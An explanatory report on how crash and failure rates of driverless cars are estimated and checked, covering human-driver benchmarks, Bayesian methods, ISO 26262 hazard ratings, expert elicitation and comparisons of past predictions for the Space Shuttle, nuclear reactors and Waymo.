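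Some comparisons go wrong because they confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts every one of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a robotaxi look nearly 1.8 times worse than it is.

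*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses data from cameras and sensors in human-driven ride-hailing cars in San Francisco instead of police reports. These drivers had one crash of any size every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles, which is 27 times the police-reported rate. The paper assumes that each driver causes half of their crashes, or one every 30,829 miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would then need only 92,000 miles without causing a crash to show with 95% confidence that it causes crashes less often than these drivers.

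By February 2024, Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had driven 1.24 million miles and had 21 crashes, of which Jäger and colleagues blamed five on the car. Human drivers would have caused about 40 crashes over the same distance, so the reduction is 88%. Counting all crashes regardless of fault, Waymo's cars had 21 and human drivers would have had about 80, a reduction of 74%. The 74% figure is more trustworthy because the 88% figure relies on the researchers' judgments of the car's fault, made from often incomplete crash reports, and on an assumed share of fault for human drivers.

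The average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating that average does not make a car "safe". Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash two-thirds as often as the whole population. Compared with such drivers, Waymo's reduction in the study by Teoh and colleagues would be 53% instead of 68%. Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars changes the result less. Waymo describes an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its injury claims were 92% lower than those for all cars and 90% lower than those for recent models.

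About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without improving the driving. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

The benchmark also has to match the type of road and the city. On freeways, human drivers are involved in about 5 fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix and 14 in Atlanta. Driverless cars with a rate of 14 on Phoenix freeways would match Atlanta's human drivers but have nearly three times the fatal crash rate of Phoenix's.

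### Other companies and new software

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo is the exception in publishing its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed its service, but could not calculate a crash rate. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the study period. Tesla reports its crashes, but its crash rate can be compared with Waymo's only if it also publishes its miles by city and separates those driven without a human supervisor.

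Crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold that month. Future studies should be easier, since researchers will have fewer reports of trivial incidents to read.

Another problem is that the car keeps changing. Waymo pools miles from all software versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The car may have improved, but the drop could also be chance, because the rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, respectively. An update can also make a car worse, as did the release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. A pooled record is good evidence about the current version only if the developer has other reasons to believe the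 latest update did no harm.

### Adding a record to a model's estimate

When a record is short, an analyst can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, to combine the record with an earlier estimate from a system model. The earlier estimate is called the prior.

Suppose a system model puts the rate of fatal crashes at 10⁻⁸ per mile. The analyst has to say how much that estimate is worth, and can do so in miles. A gamma distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate, has a shape a and a weight b, and its mean is a/b. With a weight of 50 million miles and a shape of 0.5, the mean is 10⁻⁸. After k events in m miles, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution with mean

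(a + k)/(b + m)

If the fleet then has 3 fatal crashes in 100 million miles, the new estimate is 3.5/150 million, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. This is a weighted average of the model's 10⁻⁸ and the record's 3 × 10⁻⁸. The record gets twice the weight because it covers 100 million miles, while the model's estimate is weighted as 50 million. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁸.

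The weight is a judgment, and it matters:

| Weight of the model's estimate | Shape | After 3 events in 100 million miles | After none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million miles | 0.05 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 million miles | 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.33 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 500 million miles | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 × 10⁻⁸ |

After a clean record, giving the model the smallest weight produces an estimate 20 times lower than the model's, so it is not a cautious choice for an analyst who distrusts the model. This happens because a gamma distribution with a very small shape puts most of its probability on rates close to zero and a little on very high ones, and a clean record rules out the high ones. Few people who distrust a model believe the rate is distributed that way. It would be better to base the weight on how well past predictions of the same kind matched later records.

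Insurers use similar weighted averages to combine a city's own record with the pooled record of all cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's Phoenix record a weight of 0.46 and its Austin record 0.12. This lowers the estimate for Austin from the raw rate of 10.2 reported crashes per million miles, the highest of four cities, to 6.1, close to the pooled rate of 5.6.

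The raw rate is probably far too high, though, because the paper underestimates the miles driven. It estimates that Waymo cars drove 7.3 million miles in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, based on the city's share of all Waymo miles up to the end of 2025. That share is too low for the later months because Waymo's service there was new and growing fast. Waymo's published totals imply about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. Averaging with other cities hid much of the error, but it can't correct the mileage.

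### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a whole prior distribution. The analyst states only two beliefs: the probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, and the lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested, so the analyst can't bias the result toward optimism by choosing a convenient formula for the prior.

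Suppose the claim is that the rate is below p, where p is larger than ε. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Confidence in the claim is then

c = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

and solving for n gives the miles needed:

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε to a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence, the formula gives:

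| Belief beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An analyst who starts out 50% sure needs about as many miles as the rule of three requires. The first row requires fewer miles only because the analyst starts out 90% sure and needs little evidence to reach 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, but say justifying a strong enough belief remains an unsolved problem. The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however far the fleet drives.

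After one death, a fleet needs 243 million miles to claim a rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ by the classical method and 3.9 billion by the conservative one, even with a 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal. The worst prior after a death assumes that a good car would have the lowest possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car is good. Nobody can measure the lowest possible rate, but setting it at 10⁻¹² instead would cut the requirement by 1.7 billion miles, to 2.2 billion.

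### Popov's objection

Popov argues that conservative Bayesian inference can be slightly too optimistic when there are no accidents and is far too pessimistic after one or two. The pessimism comes from how the method treats the lowest possible accident rate. It can be too optimistic because it tracks a single overall rate and ignores where the miles were driven.

Popov compares it with the model used in the earlier example of car B, whose forecast got worse although it had no crash. The forecast for Popov's whole fleet of five cars also gets worse without a crash. The cars drive 500 miles in total, with 25% of the miles in the worst condition instead of the expected 10%.

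| Forecast for the fleet | Crash probability per mile |
|---|---|
| Before the drive | 0.0023 |
| After 500 miles without a crash, if the mix had stayed as expected | 0.0020 |
| After 500 miles without a crash, with the updated mix | 0.0025 |
| After 500 miles with two crashes, with the updated mix | 0.0032 |

Two crashes are unsurprising, because the original probabilities imply 1.6 crashes on those miles. The two crashes raise the forecast by about 40%, whereas Popov says the conservative method's predictions after the same crashes are too pessimistic to be of much use.

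Popov is probably right about the mix of driving conditions, and Zhao and colleagues list testing in diverse environments as future work. However, the numbers are invented, and a crash-free record can worsen the forecast only if the mix shifts a lot while the record is still short. Hundreds of millions of miles would make the estimates for each condition much more precise, but a shift in the mix would still matter when a company enters a new city.

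Popov proposes estimating the accident probability in each condition from the whole fleet, then weighting the estimates by the conditions that a particular car or planned city will face. This requires crash counts and mileage for each condition. Waymo publishes its mileage by small map area, which covers location. Human drivers' mileage is harder to break down by condition because public figures are annual averages that don't separate day from night, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

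## Estimates from experts and stakeholders

Developers ask people for their judgment when a car has no road record and a system model lacks data. Engineers from carmakers and their suppliers meet to rate hazards, and specialists give probabilities for quantities nobody has measured. Regulators, safety groups, emergency services and residents comment on draft rules, as ETSC did in Europe, or speak at hearings such as the one in San Francisco after the power cut. Ratings and probabilities are estimates that can be wrong, but a comment may also express how much risk someone is willing to accept, which later crash counts can't refute.

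### How carmakers rate a hazard

The international standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics. For each dangerous event, a team rates severity, exposure and controllability. These are the scales of the 2011 edition, as summarized by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*:

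| Rating | Severity | Exposure: how often the situation occurs | Controllability: people who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | practically never | people can generally control it |
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | severe, possibly life-threatening injuries | a few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more |
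| 3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries | once a month or more | less than 90% |
| 4 | – | almost every drive | – |

The team then looks up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in a table. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. QM ("quality management") ranks below A and brings no special requirements. Adding the three ratings reproduces all 36 entries in the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

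Suppose the event is that the car's software fails to detect a broken-down van on a fast road. If there is one such van every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month encounters one about once a month.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car overlooks a broken-down van | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| A driverless car overlooks any stationary vehicle, including the end of a queue | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
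| The same, but a human driver brakes in time in at least 99% of cases | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |

The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part, and is not a failure probability. For example, the standard highly recommends injecting faults during software tests at level D, but only recommends it at lower levels. Stricter levels cost more, and Khastgir and colleagues warn that this biases the industry toward low ratings.

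Adding the ratings is still much like multiplying probabilities. A controllability rating of 1 means that at most 1% of people can't avoid the harm, a rating of 2 raises that limit to 10%, and the exposure classes are also very roughly a factor of ten apart.

### Twelve specialists and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts agree on these ratings. They recruited twelve people with experience of automotive safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in the standard's committee discussions. The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel. Three groups of four rated two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking for no reason.

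The organizers ran four 25-minute rounds. They reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the moderators in place. Before the third round, they handed out rules for severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed and distance.

| Round | Rules? | Levels for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Levels for needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
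| 2 | no | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | yes | all different, up to two levels apart | all different, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | yes | up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought that hitting a pedestrian needed no special requirements, and the other two rated it three levels higher. The paper's abstract reports that the rules reduced variation, but variation was no lower in the third round than in the first. The agreement on needless braking in the fourth round may also be partly due to practice, since no group worked without rules for comparison. One group still rated the severity of needless braking at 2 and the others at 1, so the groups reached the same level for different reasons.

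The rules left room for different assumptions. In the second round, without rules, all three groups gave hitting a pedestrian a severity of 3. Under the rules, when a pod going faster than 16 km/h hits a pedestrian, the severity is 2 if the pedestrian is moving at less than 2 km/h and 3 if the pedestrian is walking faster. Two groups switched to 2 when they used the rules. The organizers had written no rule for exposure because they expected everyone to choose 4, but the exposure ratings for this event varied more than the other two ratings.

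Agreement wouldn't have shown that the ratings were right, either. Under one part of the controllability rules, a pod counts as harder to control below 11 km/h than at 11 to 16 km/h with the same braking and time to impact, which looks like a mistake. The organizers had told participants not to question the rules, so a perfectly consistent group would have reproduced the apparent mistake.

### Weighting experts by their answers

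Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, discuss them and estimate again. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst instead starts by testing the experts with "seed" questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For a panel on car crashes, a seed question might be how many road accidents killed or injured someone in Germany in 2024 (290,701).

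For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the scale into four bins with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the N true answers that fell into the bins, the analyst computes

T = 2N [ s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄) ]

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were all correct would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Narrow ranges are more useful than wide ones, so there is also an information score,

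I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the scale that the bins cover, averaged over all questions. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions. Their misses fall evenly above and below their ranges, and no cut-off applies.

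| Expert's 90% ranges | Share of the scale covered | True answers outside | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60% | 2 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 76% |
| Medium | 40% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Narrow | 20% | 6 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 1% |

The analyst then asks the experts how likely the car is to overlook more than one in 100,000 stationary vehicles. They answer 20%, 5% and 1%, in the order of the table. The weighted average is 16%, and the unweighted average is 9%.

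However, a single answer can change the weights a lot. If one more true answer had fallen inside the medium expert's ranges, that expert's calibration would have been 0.31, their weight 48%, and the weighted average 13%.

### Whether the weighting helps

Experts' estimates need checking. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

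Whether weighting fixes this depends on how it is tested. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, that comparison judged performance by the method's own score, on the same questions used to set the weights.

A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. In an early test of this kind, the weighted answers beat equally weighted ones in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used about 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that the weighted answers did better in 26 of 33 studies. An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty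 quantification and weighting*, found the same in 42 of 49. The weighted answers were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54), but their narrower ranges made up for it.

The advantage therefore seems real, but it is modest for single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one number from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's. Combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave errors only about 13% larger than the weighted method's. Most of the gain thus came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Cooke and colleagues call the overall gain a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of 39%.

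One of their seed questions was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The middle values given by 48 experts averaged 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true answer, 200.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the analyses of 45, 33 and 49 studies. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that other researchers have found equal weights about as good or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

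Seed questions also tend to resemble one another, for example when they ask for the same statistic in several regions. One surprise can then make an expert miss many answers at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but the corrections depend on how the analyst models the links between questions.

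### When an expert's number deserves trust

Weighting experts' estimates doesn't help if none of the experts can know the answer. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several fields and concluded that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing only for well-understood local causal mechanisms. For example, an engineer who knows a car's speed and braking can work out whether it will stop before hitting a van, but the same reasoning doesn't show how often new software will overlook one.

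Experts might still do better than other people because they have seen more data or have practiced forecasting. With rare accidents, however, they have few past cases to learn from and almost never find out whether their estimates were right. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters judged death rates, which they dealt with at work, only slightly better than lay people did. Forecasting tournaments have identified people who are unusually good at predicting news events, but those events happen or fail to happen soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. An estimated rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile can't be scored that way before the miles have been driven. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, Richard Feynman complained that "engineering judgement" at NASA "just means they're going to make up numbers". Rae and Alexander regard an expert's estimate of a very low accident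 rate as an endorsement of the design and the development process, even if it looks like a measurement.

They also found no evidence that complicated ways of combining estimates, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, beat a simple average. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But "simple average" is ambiguous when the estimates differ by powers of ten. If two experts estimate 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ crashes per hour, the ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁵, while averaging the exponents gives 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower. The ordinary average is the right risk for a single trip if each expert is equally likely to be correct, but the lower estimate barely affects it.

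Later results on Cooke's method somewhat weaken the case for an unweighted average of expert estimates. The main objection remains that seed questions need answers that can be looked up, and good performance on those may not carry over to rare failures. Rae and Alexander suggest relying on experts more to describe risks and causes and less to quantify them, and treating disagreement among independent experts as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

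### What people can supply and a calculation can't

The best argument for using expert judgment is that engineers have to make some decisions, such as which sensors and brakes to use, before there is anything to test. Ehlers, Ryeng and colleagues (2018) set out to do without expert estimates in *Bowtie Analysis without Expert Acquisition for Safety Effect Assessments*, but even they accept that such estimates may be the only data available when there are no measurements.

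People can also name hazards that nobody has put into a model. No simulation of collisions would have revealed that stopped robotaxis might block fire engines, but a firefighter could have suggested it. People overlook hazards too, as the Boeing engineers did with the single faulty sensor. Rae and Alexander report that experts tend to focus on whatever the question describes in most detail, so it should help to ask people with different jobs and let them look for information themselves.

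The third reason concerns values. Suppose a driverless fleet would cut a city's annual road deaths from 100 to 60 but raise deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30. Even a perfect model of these effects would not settle whether the city should accept the fleet. Pedestrians have a claim to be heard on that question, and engineers' expertise gives them no greater say. Touzet and colleagues therefore leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers and democratic deliberation, although they want regulators to compare developers' calculations with the limit that results.

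### The judgment inside a model

An estimate from a model still depends on judgment. Someone has to define what counts as a failure, as Norden and colleagues did when they included some of openpilot's near misses. Someone also has to decide which causes to include, which of them are independent, and what values to give parameters without data, such as the accident rates after late detections in Popov and colleagues' model of road hazards.

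Ehlers and colleagues tried to deal with the last problem by using the full range of answers experts might give instead of asking them. They used a bowtie analysis, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an accident to a tree of its possible consequences. The accident was a car leaving a road with an 80 km/h limit and hitting a guardrail. They listed 18 possible causes, such as speeding, fatigue, worn tires and poor road surfaces, and two protections, the seat belt and the guardrail. They then varied the probabilities in steps from "highly improbable" to "highly probable" and recalculated the results.

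This shows how well a system must perform to achieve a given safety benefit. A warning system noticeably reduced crashes only if it made the causes it addressed "very improbable" or less likely still. An automatic emergency call halved the chance of certain serious injuries only if its success was at least "moderately probable". A road authority can use such thresholds without relying on anyone's best guess of the actual probabilities.

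The thresholds depend on the structure of the model, however. The crash happens if any one of the 18 causes occurs, and the causes are independent. With the example probabilities in the study, the chance of a crash is about 98%, because the researchers assumed for illustration that a crash was nearly certain. Suppose instead that every cause has a probability of 2.5%, the lowest typical value among their inputs. The chance of a crash is then

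1 − 0.975¹⁸ ≈ 37%

With nine such causes it would be 20%. The result therefore depends on a judgment about whether to list "brake defect" and "antilock braking system defect" separately, and a sweep over the probabilities won't reveal this effect. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge it, and also that real causes are linked. For example, a drunk driver is more likely to speed. The sweep also covers every word on the scale but not the full range of probabilities. If "highly improbable" means about 2.5%, nobody can use the scale to express a probability of one in a million.

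Recent models of risks from AI rely on judgment even more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios in which criminals or states use AI for cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The values for attacks without AI came from threat reports, past cases and expert review. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these values would change with AI systems that could solve increasingly hard test problems, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other scenarios. The researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation on each set of answers and pooled the results.

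The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about AI's effect grew as the test problems got harder. They may have seemed closer on probabilities partly because a probability can't exceed 1, so even estimates as different as 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ are close in absolute terms. Disagreements also compound, so if one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each ten times another's, the totals differ by a factor of a thousand.

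Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, but that doesn't make the total more accurate. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether splitting a question into parts improves forecasts, because the experts' errors can cancel out but the choice of parts adds others.

The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often gave lower estimates of quantities. They were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI systems. Simulated experts that run on the same language model probably share many of its mistakes, so their greater certainty is not evidence that they were right.

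## Model predictions compared with what happened

A long record of use is the best check on an estimated failure probability, whether the estimate came from a model or from experts. Few systems have both a published estimate and enough later use to test it. The Space Shuttle and nuclear power plants do, and the early risk of both seems to have been several times what analysts could calculate from the causes they knew about. For self-driving cars, the evidence so far is indirect.

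### Two losses in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers estimated the chance of losing the vehicle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management estimated it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

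NASA had data that contradicted management's estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets and that extra care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

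NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The table compares this record with the estimates that Feynman reported and others collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). It treats each estimate as if it applied to every flight.

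| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Limited assessment of 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Another limited assessment | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
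| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The record rules out management's figure and makes both of Wiggins's figures look very poor. Two losses are compatible with any average risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, so the record isn't enough to choose among the remaining figures.

The risk also changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at each stage of the program. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The space news site collectSPACE reported 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. The two accounts may describe different versions of the calculation, but both put the early risk at around ten times the engineers' estimate. If the higher figures are right, NASA had only a 7% chance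 of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, a record that officials had treated as evidence of safety.

The analysts built the two accidents into the model, so these retrospective figures are not an independent test of it. They are more useful for showing how much the earlier models could have missed. Benjamin recalculated the risks as if the two accidents had never revealed their causes. The actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found just before Challenger, and still about three times what one could have found before the 87th flight.

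The redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's total risk by about 40%. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, more debris struck the vehicle and the risk rose by about 80%.

Other rockets also had a higher initial loss probability than the known causes would have implied, about ten times higher for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no such gap because its engineers had built it from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Across these programs, the chance of a loss halved about every 40 flights because engineers removed each cause after it appeared.

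### Core melts per reactor-year

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first detailed probabilistic assessment of a whole nuclear plant. It put the chance of an accident that melts the reactor core at 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had operated for a combined total of about 15,000 years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The predicted rate implies 0.75 accidents over that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

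How badly the prediction did depends on what counts:

| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
| Reactors that melted | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times as high |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times as high |
| Accidents from causes analysts knew about | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times as high |

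Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which explains the second row. They are hardly independent evidence, because one tsunami disabled all three. The third row is somewhat biased against the study, because a count that stops right after an accident overstates the rate.

One can also argue for leaving some reactors out. The study's estimate was for American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no commercial American counterpart. Counting only American plants leaves one event, Three Mile Island. With a single event, the 95% interval for the rate spans a factor of more than 200, making the comparison nearly useless. Others would add reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966.

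Benjamin and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the study estimated the known risks reasonably well. They class only Fukushima as a known risk, and concede that some people would disagree. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was wrong, which the study had left out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. The last row is reasonable support for the study's calculations, but people living near a reactor face the total risk, including the causes the analysts missed.

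### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They kept 72 that involved a passenger vehicle, happened on roads with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or less, and took place where Waymo's map still matched the road. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and similar material without knowing what Waymo wanted the results for.

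The researchers then replaced one human-driven vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car, which gave 91 simulations. If the original driver had been speeding toward an intersection, a Waymo car obeying the limit would arrive a few seconds later and could miss the other vehicle by luck. To prevent this, the researchers first calculated when the Waymo car would reach the crash point if the other vehicle weren't there, and shifted its start so that the two would still meet. They started the Waymo car far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle, and let the software drive.

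| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the dangerous situation | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In 20 of the 32 crashes that the responding car avoided, it never had to brake or swerve hard. In all three unchanged crashes, someone hit the car from behind. In the four less severe crashes, another driver turned left across the car's path at the last moment. The car's braking cut the chance of a serious injury from 48% to 37% in one of these four crashes and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

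The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. It mostly requires staying in the lane, obeying traffic lights and keeping a safe distance, and the software doesn't drink or fall asleep. Even if these were 52 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.6%.

Some simplifications made the test harder for the car. The other road user never braked or swerved, although real people often do. Other simplifications made the test easier, because the simulated sensors always performed at their average level, most of the surrounding traffic was missing, and each crash had only one reconstruction, even where the evidence was limited.

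The replays can't give a collision probability, because every case is a crash that humans had. If human drivers have fatal crashes at a rate h per mile and the car avoids a share e of them, its own rate is

h(1 − e) + s

where s is the rate of fatal crashes that only the car would cause. With h = 10⁻⁸ and e = 90%, the remaining human-type crashes come to 10⁻⁹ per mile. A software fault that killed someone once in 100 million miles would raise the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, worse than the human rate, and the replays would never reveal it. Scanlon and colleagues say plainly that their study doesn't cover crashes that the car itself starts. They also expect new situations to arise because people misread the car's intentions or drive differently around it.

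The later record broadly supports the replays' predictions about types of crash, but not about how often each type will happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* describes a comparison over 56.7 million driverless miles that found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and a significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes with injuries. Reports from California's early test programs, from 2014 to 2017, mostly described other drivers hitting autonomous cars from behind, the one type of crash that couldn't be prevented in the replays.

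### Has anyone checked a predicted rate?

Before it releases software, Waymo runs "simulated deployments" to estimate how often the car would have collided, so it can compare that rate with human drivers' (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). It checks the simulation's assumptions with closed-course tests, and considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own. It hasn't published the predicted rates alongside the actual rates after release.

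A rough comparison is still possible for minor contacts. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact from about 6.1 million test miles, nearly all with a trained operator on board. When an operator had taken over, the researchers simulated what would have happened without the takeover. They counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, or 7.7 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' data show 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars over roughly the next 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million.

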